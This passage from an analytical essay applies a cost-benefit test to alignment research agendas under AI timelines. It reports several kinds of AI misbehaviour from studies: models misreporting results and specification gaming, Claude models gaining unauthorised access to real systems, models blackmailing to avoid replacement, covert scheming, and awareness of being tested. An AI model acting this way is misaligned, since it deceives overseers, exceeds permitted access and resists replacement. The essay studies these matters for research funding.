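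Some readers worried that a mistaken agenda could entrench bad ideas. One also suspected motivated reasoning, because researchers who have worked on theory for years have an obvious reason to like Nesov's conclusion. That reader guessed that early deadlines still make such work about ten times less useful.

A rough calculation gives a similar answer. Suppose there is a 50% chance that suitable AI arrives in time and a 50% chance that somebody runs it on the agenda. Suppose the earlier human work raises the AI's chance of success by 20 percentage points. That work is then worth 5% of the full benefit. If M is three, a threshold agenda that needs nine years has another 5% chance of being ready without this help, for a total of about 10%. The possibility of AI finishing the work can therefore double the very low value of a long agenda when the deadline is near.

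The funder can tell from what a team writes down whether it is serious about this route. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* recommends detailed research proposals, records of failed experiments, and notes on how researchers reached their results. Nesov's post implies that ways of checking the work should come first. A team that expects AI to take over its research should also postpone heavy engineering, which AI will soon make cheaper, and spend its time on the ideas.

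### Research that has to happen in sequence

Nate Soares, who co-wrote MIRI's 2014 agenda, is much less hopeful about speeding up such work. He observes that alignment researchers with a strong vision of their own seldom join an existing programme, and that each newcomer follows a different intuition. Adding more of them therefore mostly adds more programmes, whereas if their efforts "stacked", four times as many researchers would finish in about a quarter of the time. Collaborators and support staff might make one of these researchers about twice as fast.

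Soares illustrates this with a model in which every path would succeed after 30 years. Adding people doesn't help in this model, since the first success still comes 30 years after the first person started. In reality some paths are shorter than others, so it helps to try several. If each path is equally likely to take any time from 10 to 50 years, one researcher needs 30 years on average, while the fastest of four on separate paths needs 18. Four researchers who could divide the work on one path perfectly would need only seven and a half. Even 18 years is optimistic, because it assumes that every path leads to a solution.

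Soares bases this on experience, including several failed attempts to get leading researchers to stack, but accepts that others might succeed. Resolution is trying to do so by bringing researchers from different areas into one organisation, so that a partial success in one area can fill a gap in another. Teams that share ideas every six months get only six exchanges in three years, while people who work in the same building could have hundreds.

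Whether AI gets around the problem depends on the kind of help it provides. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates that AI may be making researchers at Anthropic about ten times as productive. Cotra compares this to the researcher having ten days for each day that passes outside, which is much more useful than having nine extra colleagues. Such help would shorten even work that must be done in sequence. Running more copies of an AI model would help less, since the copies may all start from the same intuition. They might cooperate better than Soares's visionaries, but they would also share blind spots.

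### Where AI has already helped

The strongest evidence for faster research comes from problems whose answers can be checked. Resolution gives the example of the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among a set of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. Frontier models recently disproved it. According to Resolution, people developed the automation behind the recent successes on Erdős's problems interactively, then let it run unattended on a large set of well-defined problems. But mathematicians had already stated those problems precisely, and in alignment, stating the problem precisely is often a large part of the job.

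Resolution argues that theory will make automated alignment research more productive. AI agents can produce far more ideas than people have time to assess, so progress depends on rejecting bad ones with little effort. Proofs rule out bad ideas more reliably than experiments do, and Resolution plans to use both.

How much AI speeds up research could depend heavily on how long its work takes to check. Suppose a task takes a person ten days. An AI agent can attempt it in one day, but only half of its attempts are correct. If a person needs three days to judge each attempt, a correct result takes eight days on average, only 1.25 times as fast as without AI. If a computer can check the same agent's attempts immediately, a correct result takes two days on average, which is five times as fast.

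Easy measurement doesn't guarantee faster progress, though. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) found that mathematical discoveries and discoveries of software vulnerabilities had sped up, but it found no clear acceleration in seven records of algorithmic efficiency, including the time needed to train small neural networks, which are also easy to measure. In a more encouraging test, reported in *fable is sota at cifar speedrun and specification gaming*, Claude Fable 5 achieved a state-of-the-art result on another easily measured task, training an image classifier to 94% accuracy as quickly as possible. But it also stood out for specification gaming, which means satisfying the wording of a task while missing its purpose.

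### Where judgement is still the obstacle

Models do worse when they have to decide what is worth trying. Epoch AI tested whether GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 could equal a human method they had never seen, which trains a model on its own earlier mistakes. Each had 3,000 hours of computing time on specialised chips. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, or 35% on a generous reading, and Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

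Both models also made their results look better by repeating nearly identical training runs and benefiting from random variation. In its notes, Fable 5 described some of these runs as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". It barely mentioned them in its write-up, and Sol left them out of its own. People had to check everything as a result, which uses up much of the time that automation saves.

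Kirgis and colleagues tested a less structured kind of research. They gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished papers, with six days and $3,000 of AI usage for each, then asked researchers who had written the original papers to review the results. One paper was close to alignment research because it was about controlling the characters that language models adopt. The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, but their papers scored 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

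The agents proposed sensible hypotheses, often similar to the original authors', but dropped them after small tests. One had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. AI reviewers pointed out many of the faults the human experts later found, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents stopped with more than half of their AI budget unspent. The reviewers knew AI had written the papers, and two papers are a small sample. But a repeat of one experiment with a different model and software failed in much the same ways.

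These tests used models that developers have since replaced, so they probably understate what AI can do now. More recent results are still mixed. In October, Epoch AI tried the newest models on its own staff's work, including planning research projects, and the best two met 65% of its standards on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

When research gets a low score, people at least know it is bad. Bowkis and colleagues are more concerned about alignment research that looks right but isn't. They distinguish "crisp" tasks, such as proving a theorem, from "fuzzy" ones, where experts may disagree about whether the answer is good. Nobody can safely release a possibly dangerous AI to see whether it causes a disaster, so researchers study substitutes, such as its answers to tests of honesty. Deciding what these substitutes show about the real danger is a fuzzy task,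 and people often get such judgements wrong. If developers train agents to produce research that people approve of, the remaining mistakes will tend to be the ones people don't notice.

Combining the results of several studies can also mislead if the studies share a mistake. Suppose a model has a 20% chance of secretly pursuing its own goals, and ten studies each have a 50% chance of missing this if it is true. If all ten find nothing and their errors are independent, the chance that the model is secretly pursuing its own goals falls to about 0.02%. If there is also a 10% chance that the studies share a mistaken assumption that would make all of them miss it, the chance falls only to about 2.5%, which is a hundred times as high. AI-written studies are especially likely to share mistakes, because the same model may have produced all of them.

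Other sciences gradually correct their errors as later experiments fail. Alignment researchers may not get that chance, since the first sign of a mistake could be the release of a dangerous system. A funder should therefore be wary of counting fuzzy work as finished just because AI has produced it quickly.

### OpenAI's research intern

In October 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called it plausible that the company would have "an intern-level AI research assistant" by September 2026 and a "legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, according to Ammon News' *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern* (2026).

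On 6 September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* (2026) that it had met the first target. It defined an intern as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set priorities and decide which results to pursue.

OpenAI met the target by this definition, so the goal has k = 1. But Altman's phrase hadn't specified any test, and OpenAI judged the result by its own measurements. Figures the company released in November suggest that the AI intern's performance is uneven. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that AI agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and 79% of checks on training runs, but failed about 75% of complex coding tasks involving the software that runs models. These figures don't contradict the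 announcement, because its definition allowed human direction and didn't require reliability.

For an alignment funder, this is mainly evidence about the deadline. An AI company said it would automate part of its research within 11 months and, by its own account, did so on time. That supports using m = 1, which assumes AI progress arrives when forecast. OpenAI also says its 2028 researcher could work on safety and alignment. If so, the system that could finish difficult alignment research would arrive at about the same time as one that could speed up the rest of AI development.

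### What a speed-up does to k and the deadline

The funder can adjust k by splitting the agenda into checkable work and work that depends on judgement. If c is the share of the original working time that goes on checkable work, the new multiplier is:

new k = k × (c/s₁ + (1 − c)/s₂)

Here s₁ is the speed-up for checkable work and s₂ the speed-up for judgement. This table uses s₁ = 5 and s₂ = 1.25, from the ten-day task, for a threshold agenda whose result was promised in three years but would have taken six without the speed-ups (k = 2). It again leaves out the adoption lag.

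| Agenda | New k | Years needed | Chance of finishing in time, M = 6 | Chance of finishing in time, M = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No help from AI | 2 | 6.0 | 37% | 14% |
| 80% checkable | 0.64 | 1.9 | 73% | 53% |
| 20% checkable | 1.36 | 4.1 | 51% | 26% |

If AI speeds up alignment research without affecting the deadline, both kinds of agenda benefit. If it also doubles the pace of AI development, M falls from six to three. The mostly checkable agenda's chance of finishing in time still rises, from 37% to 53%, but the judgement-heavy agenda's chance falls to 26%, lower than if AI had helped nobody. With these speed-ups, an agenda gains overall only if more than half of its working time is spent on checkable work. Even if AI answered every checkable question instantly, an agenda that is 80% judgement would go only about 1.6 times as fast, which is too little to offset the doubled pace of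 AI development.

The result depends on how much faster AI development has become. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's central estimate for Anthropic was a speedup of about 2 times, which falls to 1.4 times when the analysis includes models from other companies. At 1.4 times, even the judgement-heavy agenda comes out slightly ahead.

Cotra estimates that AI may make Anthropic's researchers ten times as productive while only doubling the pace of progress, because progress also depends on computing power for training and experiments. Alignment theory needs little computing power, so the same help could speed it up more. *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* takes this advantage into account but still ranks alignment theory as the hardest of ten research areas to automate. Theory scores 10 out of 10 for not depending on computing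 power but 1.4 for clear feedback, on which research into making training more efficient scores 9.1. The scores combine one person's judgement with those of three AI models, so the order is more informative than the numbers. The author expects AI to speed up most capabilities research tenfold before it does the same for safety research.

The funder must also avoid counting the same speed-up twice. Forecasts of the deadline from November 2026 already reflect faster AI development, so a funder who uses them shouldn't halve M again. A team's schedule may also assume help from AI, as Resolution's plans do. In that case, the funder should change k only if the team is working faster than it expected.

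Lowering the central k from 2 to about 1 seems reasonable for a schedule that doesn't assume such help, if most of the results are checkable and the team already uses AI well. The formula gives 0.64, but it assumes that AI fits smoothly into the team's work and that checking catches every error. For agendas that rely heavily on judgement, the evidence doesn't yet justify a k below about 1.5. AI may also do little to shorten the adoption lag, and each year of lag reduces the chances in the table by 15% of their value at M = 6 and 28% at M = 3.

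## Applying the test to six kinds of alignment research

A funder can run the same calculation on very different kinds of alignment research. The grid here combines k = 1, 3 and 5 with f = 1, 0.3 and 0.1, which is harsher than the central estimates of k = 2 and f = 0.5. The middle case, k = 3 and f = 0.3, is the most informative because it is pessimistic but plausible.

| Kind of research | Promised years to a usable result | Payoff | Full benefit (next best use = 1) |
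|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 10 | Threshold | 20 |
| Heuristic arguments | 3 | Threshold | 20 |
| Interpretability | 1.5 | Incremental | 5 |
| Debate | 2 | Threshold | 10 |
| Training methods | 1 | Incremental | 5 |
| Evaluations and misaligned test models | 0.5 | Incremental | 5 |

These inputs are judgements, apart from the 18 months for interpretability, which is the longest horizon in Anthropic's current plans for that work. The least certain is the last column, which compares the agenda's full result, if it were in use today, with the next best use of the money. A method gets 20 if it would still work on AI far more capable than people, and 5 if it would improve systems built much as they are now. Debate gets 10 because it might let people supervise AI somewhat more capable than they are.

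The calculation uses the earlier formulas for threshold and incremental payoffs, with a fixed cost and M set to six years. It leaves out the adoption lag and any speed-up from AI. An agenda passes if its discounted value is at least 1.

### Agent foundations

Agent foundations, the subject of MIRI's 2014 agenda, is meant to give engineers a theory of what an aligned AI is before they try to build one. Nobody has given a date for when that theory will be ready. Wentworth's estimate of the time until advanced AI starts at ten years.

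After 12 years, the field has produced theorems besides logical induction. Wentworth and David Lorell, for example, proved conditions under which two agents with different models of the same world will share some of their concepts, which matters if people are to make an AI pursue something they value. But engineers at AI companies don't use any of this work, and it is doubtful that other safety groups will adopt it. FutureSearch put the chance that they will at about one in three for each of Abram Demski and Thane Ruthenis, who do theoretical work of this kind.

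The agenda passes only if it finishes on time, when it is worth 3.8 at f = 1 and 1.1 at f = 0.3. At k = 3, the theory takes 30 years and is worth only 0.13 even if it is complete. To pass at k = 3, it would have to be worth about 150 times as much as the alternative, which is hard to believe of any agenda.

Defenders of agent foundations can argue, as Nesov does, that AI could finish the work. By the earlier rough estimate, the human contribution would then be worth 5% of the full benefit. This adds 1.0 at f = 1, just enough for the agenda to pass at any k, but only 0.3 at f = 0.3, which is not enough. A later deadline also helps. With Ord's median of 2038 (M = 17), the agenda narrowly passes at the middle of the grid, with 1.03. The case for agent foundations therefore depends on a distant deadline or an AI that can finish the work.

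### The Alignment Research Center's heuristic arguments

The Alignment Research Center (ARC) wants to analyse a model's weights, the numbers that determine what it does, to calculate how often it will behave catastrophically. Ordinary testing can't measure this rate when failures are rare, because a model that behaves catastrophically in one case in a million has a 99.9% chance of passing a thousand tests.

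ARC's alternative is the heuristic argument, a calculation that follows the statistics of a computation step by step. It treats quantities as unrelated unless there is a known reason to connect them. Mathematicians reason this way about prime numbers when they lack a proof. If the method worked on real models, a developer could estimate the chance of a catastrophe without having seen one, and train the model until the estimate was acceptably low.

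*Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) provides the clearest result so far. It calculates the average output of simple neural networks over random inputs without running any inputs through them. The algorithm describes the activity in each layer by its averages, correlations and some finer statistics, then works out how the next layer changes them. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, it beat sampling for the same amount of computing, in some cases by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the events being estimated became rarer, which is what ARC needs.

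But these networks were untrained, with random weights. ARC plans to start with them and then adapt the method to each step of training. ARC's *Announcing the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge* says that "even this first step remains incomplete", because the methods break down as networks get deeper. The contest offers at least $100,000 for better algorithms and starts with networks of eight hidden layers.

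Michael Winer, one of the paper's lead authors, described the rest of the plan in ARC's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*:

| What the plan needs | State of the work |
|---|---|
| Estimates for many kinds of network | Good for wide, shallow, untrained networks |
| A way to find the structure that training adds and use it in the estimates | No non-trivial example that ARC fully understands |
| A way to handle real inputs, such as users' questions | Little work so far, but now a list of definite technical problems |
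| A mathematical definition of good behaviour | The most neglected part, with tests years away |
| Detection of good results that a model gets for bad reasons (optional) | No precise statement of the problem |

Winer writes that continued failure to find good small examples for the second item would be "a huge red flag". A funder could use that as a checkpoint.

Three years is a generous reading of this table. With that input, the agenda is worth 4.5 at k = 3 if it delivers its full benefit and 1.3 if it delivers 0.3 of it. At k = 5, it passes only if it delivers the full benefit, with a value of 1.6. It is the only one of the six agendas that passes at f = 0.1, with a value of 1.2, but only if it is on time.

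For comparison, ARC's director estimates in *Returning to ARC* (Christiano, 2026) that ARC has about a 10% chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. The plan requires that everything a neural network does has a good explanation and that researchers can find those explanations with a reasonable amount of resources. Christiano thinks the first is very likely but puts the chance of the second below one half. Christiano expects the next few years of ARC's work to cut the risk of AI takeover by about a fiftieth, for example from 20% to 19.6%.

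The 10% already includes the chance of running late or failing, so a funder shouldn't also apply k and f to it. If full success is worth 20, a 10% chance of it is worth 2, and a 5% chance breaks even. A funder who thinks the head of an organisation is likely to overestimate the chance of success by a factor of two would expect to break even.

Christiano's best argument for ARC's research is that it might help if existing methods fail. Most current research tries to shape how models generalise, stop them doing harm, or detect misalignment. Christiano puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at 20–30%, and expects the methods within each of these groups to fail for much the same reasons. Another project in one of these groups therefore adds little protection, while a different approach might add a lot. ARC's bet is also specific enough that, if it is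 going to fail, Christiano sees a significant probability of finding out within 6 to 12 months. If that probability were 50%, a funder who could end a three-year grant after one year would expect to pay for two years of a failing project instead of three.

### Interpretability

For years, the main goal of interpretability was to break a model into parts and understand all of them. This was hard because single neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as cat faces and the fronts of cars. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, second models trained to re-express the first model's activity as a much larger set of features, each ideally with one meaning.

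In a 2025 update, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported giving this work lower priority after it did badly on practical tasks. When the task was to recognise harmful requests, classifiers built from the autoencoder's features did worse on unfamiliar data than a linear probe, one of the simplest kinds of classifier.

Neel Nanda, who leads the team, then made the case for moving away from ambitious reverse-engineering and towards problems that stand directly between today's systems and safe advanced AI (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*). The team would choose problems where its skills gave it an advantage and would judge progress by experiment. Sparse autoencoders show why experiments matter. Researchers spent years improving them by measures such as how well they reconstructed a model's activity, and those measures didn't reveal that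 a simpler tool would do the job better.

Anthropic's team has made the same shift. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team now focuses on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that a model's written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what it is doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning. Anthropic also uses interpretability to investigate why its models have misbehaved.

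Just as these teams were giving up on the full explanation, new evidence made it look more achievable. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026) argues that the field misread its early examples. The neuron that responded to cats and cars was detecting a V shape common to both, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of MIT Technology Review's coverage. Cammarata splits each neuron into two halves, its positive and negative activity, and estimates that in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, about 90% of these halves have one main job and another 7% or so have two related jobs. A project that Cammarata started at OpenAI in 2023 had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable.

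Cammarata calls this a working hypothesis, and the 90% depends on where one draws the line around "one job". Other studies point in the same direction:

- Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons describe a model's workings about as sparsely as the features from autoencoders do.
- Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to a model's output. In this work at Anthropic, a neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.
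- Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, the companion paper to Cammarata's essay, switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in the expert layers of one model, and its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. Short written descriptions of neurons were enough to predict with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, when the alternative was random text.

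The main difficulty now seems to be the number of neurons. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested 23 models and allowed the same 2.9% rise in error. The smallest Gemma 3 model needed about 14,000 neurons for each token (a word or part of one), and the largest about 286,000. Even if every neuron is readable, somebody has to work out what 286,000 of them are doing together. According to *Media Monitor*, Jacob Hilton of ARC said that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of the best models, and Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch.

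The grid therefore scores the practical version of interpretability, which passes at every k if it delivers its full benefit. At f = 0.3 it is worth 1.3 on time, 1.06 at k = 3 and 0.86 at k = 5, so the result in the middle of the grid is very close. Defenders of the ambitious version would say that the field abandoned a larger potential benefit because of mistaken evidence. If they are right, the ambitious version should have inputs similar to those of ARC's agenda. Christiano suggests judging it this way, though he thinks ARC's approach is significantly more likely to work.

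### Scalable oversight by debate

Scalable oversight means supervising AI on work that people can't easily check. In debate, one method for doing this, two AI systems defend opposite answers and attack each other's arguments, and a person picks the winner. The person doesn't have to check every step of a thousand-step argument, because the opponent has a reason to point out a wrong step.

Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea in *AI Safety via Debate* (2018). They showed that with perfect debaters, a judge who can check only simple claims could settle a far larger class of problems, including working out who should win many complicated games. In a small experiment, a judge that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit identified it correctly 59% of the time without a debate and 89% after one.

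The best-known test with language models came six years later. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked human judges questions about stories they hadn't read, while the AI debaters could see the text and quote from it. The judges were right 88% of the time, compared with 60% without any help. The debaters' only advantage was access to the text, so the experiment couldn't test debate with a superhuman AI, which would also reason better than the judges.

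Theorists have worked on a more basic flaw, which is that a dishonest debater can split a false claim into so many plausible pieces that even an honest opponent can't find the bad one. In 2025 Jonah Brown-Cohen, Geoffrey Irving and a colleague proposed a new format, prover-estimator debate, which the UK AI Security Institute's blog presented that June. One AI divides the claim into smaller ones, and the other estimates how likely each is to be true. The honest side can then win without much more computing power than its opponent, as long as the conclusion doesn't depend on tiny changes in those estimates. Arb Research lists this work and at least four other outputs on debate from 2025, including a sketch of how a developer might use debate to argue that a system is safe.

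With an estimated two years to a usable result, debate is worth 3.7 at k = 3 and f = 1, and 1.1 at k = 3 and f = 0.3. At k = 5 it passes only if it delivers everything it promised. Two years may be too short an estimate, because the original proposal is already eight years old. Doubling it to four years would lower the value at k = 3 and f = 0.3 from 1.1 to 0.4.

Defenders of debate can reply that judges in the 2024 paper became more accurate as the debaters became more persuasive. Debate could therefore get better as AI improves, whereas most ways of checking AI get worse. This would be a strong argument if the result also held when the debaters reason better than the judge. Even then, good supervision during training doesn't guarantee good behaviour afterwards, which is why debate gets a lower full benefit here than ARC's agenda.

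### Training methods tested on current models

Most alignment work in AI companies consists of finding bad behaviour in a model, changing the training and checking whether the behaviour goes away. Arb Research roughly estimates that more than 500 people do this full time. The promise is that each model will behave better than the last, and that the same process will keep working as models become more capable. Results can arrive within months and go straight into the next model.

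Some of the measured improvements are large. OpenAI and Apollo Research trained OpenAI's o3 to reason about written rules against deception before acting. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training* (Schoen et al., 2025) reports that covert rule-breaking then fell from 13% of test cases to 0.4%. The researchers warned that the model may have behaved better partly because it noticed it was in a test.

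In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues studied how far such improvements spread. They trained older Claude models to advise people on ethical dilemmas, and the models' own misbehaviour on a test of fictional dilemmas fell to about zero. Training on documents about Anthropic's constitution for Claude, and on stories of AI systems behaving well, also helped. Training directly on cases like those in the test improved test scores but not the results of separate audits. A funder who measured f by the test score would have given that last method far too much credit.

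Lindsey wrote in December 2026 that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is consistent with the earlier paper, which found that only some kinds of training generalize.

Alignment faults can also persist after a developer has found them. In July 2026 Anthropic reported three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests, and the UK AI Security Institute reported another in August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributes the incidents partly to poor operational security and partly to two alignment problems: motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both problems in earlier reports on its models.

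Training methods pass at every k with f = 1 or f = 0.3, though only just at k = 5, where the value is 1.02. They fail at f = 0.1 even when they arrive on time. Delay hardly matters for them, so a funder should focus on finding out whether a method works outside its developers' tests.

Advocates of this approach can point to current models, most of which Hubinger (2025), in *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, called "pretty well aligned", despite worrying about future ones. If AI improves gradually, developers will keep seeing failures that are still small enough to fix. Christiano disagrees about current models and fears that penalising bad behaviour will teach models to avoid being caught. He still gives existing methods a 70–80% chance of not breaking down before AI is broadly superhuman.

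### Evaluations and deliberately misaligned test models

Evaluations measure what a model can do and how it behaves. Researchers also train models to have a known fault, such as a hidden goal, and check whether their methods can find or remove it. Neither kind of work directly makes a model safer. The promise is that developers and governments will learn about a danger early enough to act, and that researchers will learn which safety methods work.

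This work has produced results quickly. In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Lynch and colleagues put 16 models from several companies in a fictional office where a model could blackmail an executive to avoid being replaced. The model that did this most often did so in 96% of runs. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to have a hidden goal and challenged four teams to find it. The three teams that could inspect the model's internals and training data succeeded, and the team without that access failed.

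One related goal gives a rare measurement of k. In February 2026 Anthropic committed to building, by 1 January 2027, an internal method at least as good at finding ways around its safeguards as all the participants in its public bug bounty combined. *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* records that the company finished on 6 October, after 229 of the planned 316 days, so k was about 0.7. The goal concerned misuse, in particular biological and chemical weapons, and Anthropic judged its own success. The company also had a technical plan that it expected to work, which few alignment researchers have.

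Companies use evaluations, but outsiders see only part of the evidence. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) of METR assessed Anthropic's account of the risk from misaligned models. Their review was fairly light and relied only on the internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. METR expects different terms in future.

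Evaluations pass at every k when f is 1 or 0.3, and are worth 1.3 in the middle of the grid. The grid leaves out two weaknesses. The tests can cause harm, as in Anthropic's July incidents, when a badly configured test environment let models reach the internet. They may also stop working on the models that matter most. Christiano writes that AI systems are already fully aware that they are being evaluated, so a model that wanted wide deployment would behave well in every test.

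The usual defence is that every other agenda depends on this one. Without a model known to be misaligned, nobody can tell whether an interpretability tool detects misalignment. A clear demonstration might also persuade governments to slow development. Both are good arguments for funding the work, but in both cases its value depends on what other people do with the results.

### Does the test favour quick results?

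The test accounts for the possibility that an agenda delivers late, but not the possibility that its results are useless when more capable AI arrives. The records used to estimate f mostly cover milestones, and a team can reach every milestone on current models with a method that fails on the next generation.

A funder can correct this by multiplying an agenda's value by the chance that its result will still work on the decisive systems. For methods that exist now, Christiano's estimate implies that this chance is about 75%. In the middle of the grid, this lowers the value of training methods from 1.18 to 0.89 and that of interpretability from 1.06 to 0.79, so both now fail the test. The value of evaluations drops from 1.33 to almost exactly 1. At the central estimates of k = 2 and f = 0.5, all three still pass, with values between 1.5 and 1.7.

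The same correction can count against theory. If ARC's work would matter only in the 20–30% of cases where existing methods break down, its benefit of 20 should apply only in those cases, and its value in the middle of the grid falls from 1.3 to about 0.3. Christiano expects success to reduce the risk of takeover by more than this correction implies. He also thinks there is a very good chance that existing methods could work in principle but developers apply them badly. A reliable estimate of a model's failure rate would presumably help in that case too. A funder who accepts this can keep the benefit at 20.

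Some researchers doubt that any current method will work on superhuman AI. At k = 5 and f = 0.3, ARC's agenda is worth 0.49 and training methods 1.02, so ARC's agenda is worth more if the chance that training methods keep working is below 48%. With M = 3 and k = 3, the threshold is 32%. The disagreement about quick and slow research is therefore largely about this probability, and grant records can't settle it.

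Researchers also tend to choose problems they can measure. Anthropic gives measurability as a reason for testing automated research on failures such as deception and jailbreaks, which have public benchmarks. It contrasts these with scalable oversight and with finding out what a model knows but doesn't say. Work on measurable problems produces more visible successes, so it will look better in any record of past grants, whether or not it does more to reduce the risk.

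Quick work also already has many researchers. In Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic model, if two problems are equally hard, adding five researchers to a group of 500 raises the chance of success about a twentieth as much as adding them to a group of 20. AI companies also have commercial reasons to pay for better-behaved models, so an outside grant may replace money they would have spent anyway. The values in the grid ignore both effects, so they make training methods in particular look better to a philanthropic funder than they should.

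### Which verdicts hold

With f = 1, every agenda except agent foundations passes at all three values of k. With f = 0.1, every agenda fails except ARC's, which passes only if it finishes on time. Those verdicts are fairly secure, given the assumed benefits. With f = 0.3, most verdicts are close enough that changing one input could reverse them.

The deadline is the input most likely to do so. Several forecasts from late 2026 imply an M of three years or less. At M = 3, only evaluations still pass in the middle of the grid. Training methods fall just short, at 0.95. The table gives the smallest f at which each agenda passes, followed by the assumptions behind its verdict at k = 3 and f = 0.3.

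| Kind of research | Smallest f, k = 1 | Smallest f, k = 3 | Smallest f, k = 5 | Passes, out of 9 | Verdict at k = 3, f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 0.26 | Over 1 | Over 1 | 2 | Fails unless M is at least 16.7 years |
| Heuristic arguments | 0.08 | 0.22 | 0.61 | 6 | Passes if M is at least 5.0 years and the full benefit is at least 15 |
| Interpretability | 0.23 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 5 | Passes if M is at least 5.1 years and the methods are almost certain to work on stronger AI |
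| Debate | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.53 | 5 | Passes if M is at least 5.5 years and a usable result really is two years' work |
| Training methods | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.29 | 6 | Passes if M is at least 3.4 years and the methods have at least an 85% chance of working on stronger AI |
| Evaluations and misaligned test models | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.24 | 6 | Passes if M is at least 1.7 years and the tests have at least a 75% chance of working on stronger AI |

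## Funding decisions after the test

Most verdicts in the middle of the grid would reverse if one input changed, so a funder needs options besides accepting or rejecting an agenda. It can fund a first stage of the work, or pay for an experiment to test the assumption the verdict depends on.

| Result of the test | Decision | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Passes at k = 3 and f = 0.3, whether the deadline is early or late | Fund in full | Evaluations, if the funder expects them to keep working on stronger AI |
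| Depends on how well this team delivers | Fund a first stage | ARC's heuristic arguments, which may show within a year whether they will fail |
| Depends on one factual assumption | Pay for an experiment | Training methods, which have to work outside their developers' tests |
| Fails even if everything arrives on time | Decline | Agent foundations at M = 3, without help from AI |

No experiment can determine when the deadline will fall, so if the verdict depends mainly on M, the funder has to decide how much money to bet on an early deadline and how much on a late one.

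Mistakes cost more as budgets grow. Coefficient Giving's *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* puts its commitments to technical AI safety, security and fieldbuilding at $168 million in 2024 and $351 million in 2025. It expects to pass $1 billion in 2026, and it committed $352 million in August alone. Manifund expects other large funders to grow too:

| Funder | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
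|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI | $0 | $250 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, an adviser to large donors | $60 million | $200 million |
| Macroscopic, a Swiss nonprofit | $30 million | $100 million |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | $64 million |

Many of these figures are estimates, and some funders give through others, so adding them up would count some money twice.

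### Paying to settle one assumption

Suppose an agenda costs $5 million and depends on a training method that may not work on stronger models. If the method works, the benefit equals what $8 million would achieve in its next best use; otherwise there is no benefit. A funder who puts the chance of success at 50% expects $4 million of benefit for $5 million and should decline.

If a $300,000 experiment could answer the question, the funder would pay the $5 million only after a good result. The expected gain would be 0.5 × ($8 million − $5 million) − $0.3 million, or $1.2 million. The experiment would be worth funding at any price below $1.5 million.

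An experiment is useful for a funding decision only if some result would change that decision. Before paying for the experiment, the funder should write down which result would make it decline to fund the agenda. Someone other than the applicant should run the test, for example by trying the method on a newer model with cases written after the training.

### Buying the first result separately

Suppose a full agenda costs $10 million, and the first $1 million pays for a test that has a 20% chance of succeeding and shows whether the other $9 million is worth spending. A funder who pays in two stages always spends the $1 million but spends the $9 million only if the test succeeds. The expected cost is 1 + 0.2 × 9, or $2.8 million, for the same 20% chance of success as a single $10 million grant. Success has to be worth at least $50 million to justify the single grant, but only $14 million to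 justify the staged one.

Early results are seldom that clear. In the last column of this table, the agenda still has a 20% chance of working, but a good agenda passes the first stage only 80% of the time and a bad one passes 20% of the time.

| | Single grant | Two stages, reliable first result | Two stages, unreliable first result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected cost | $10 million | $2.8 million | $3.9 million |
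| Chance of success | 20% | 20% | 16% |
| Value of success needed to break even | $50 million | $14 million | $24 million |
| Expected gain if success is worth $30 million | −$4 million | $3.2 million | $0.9 million |

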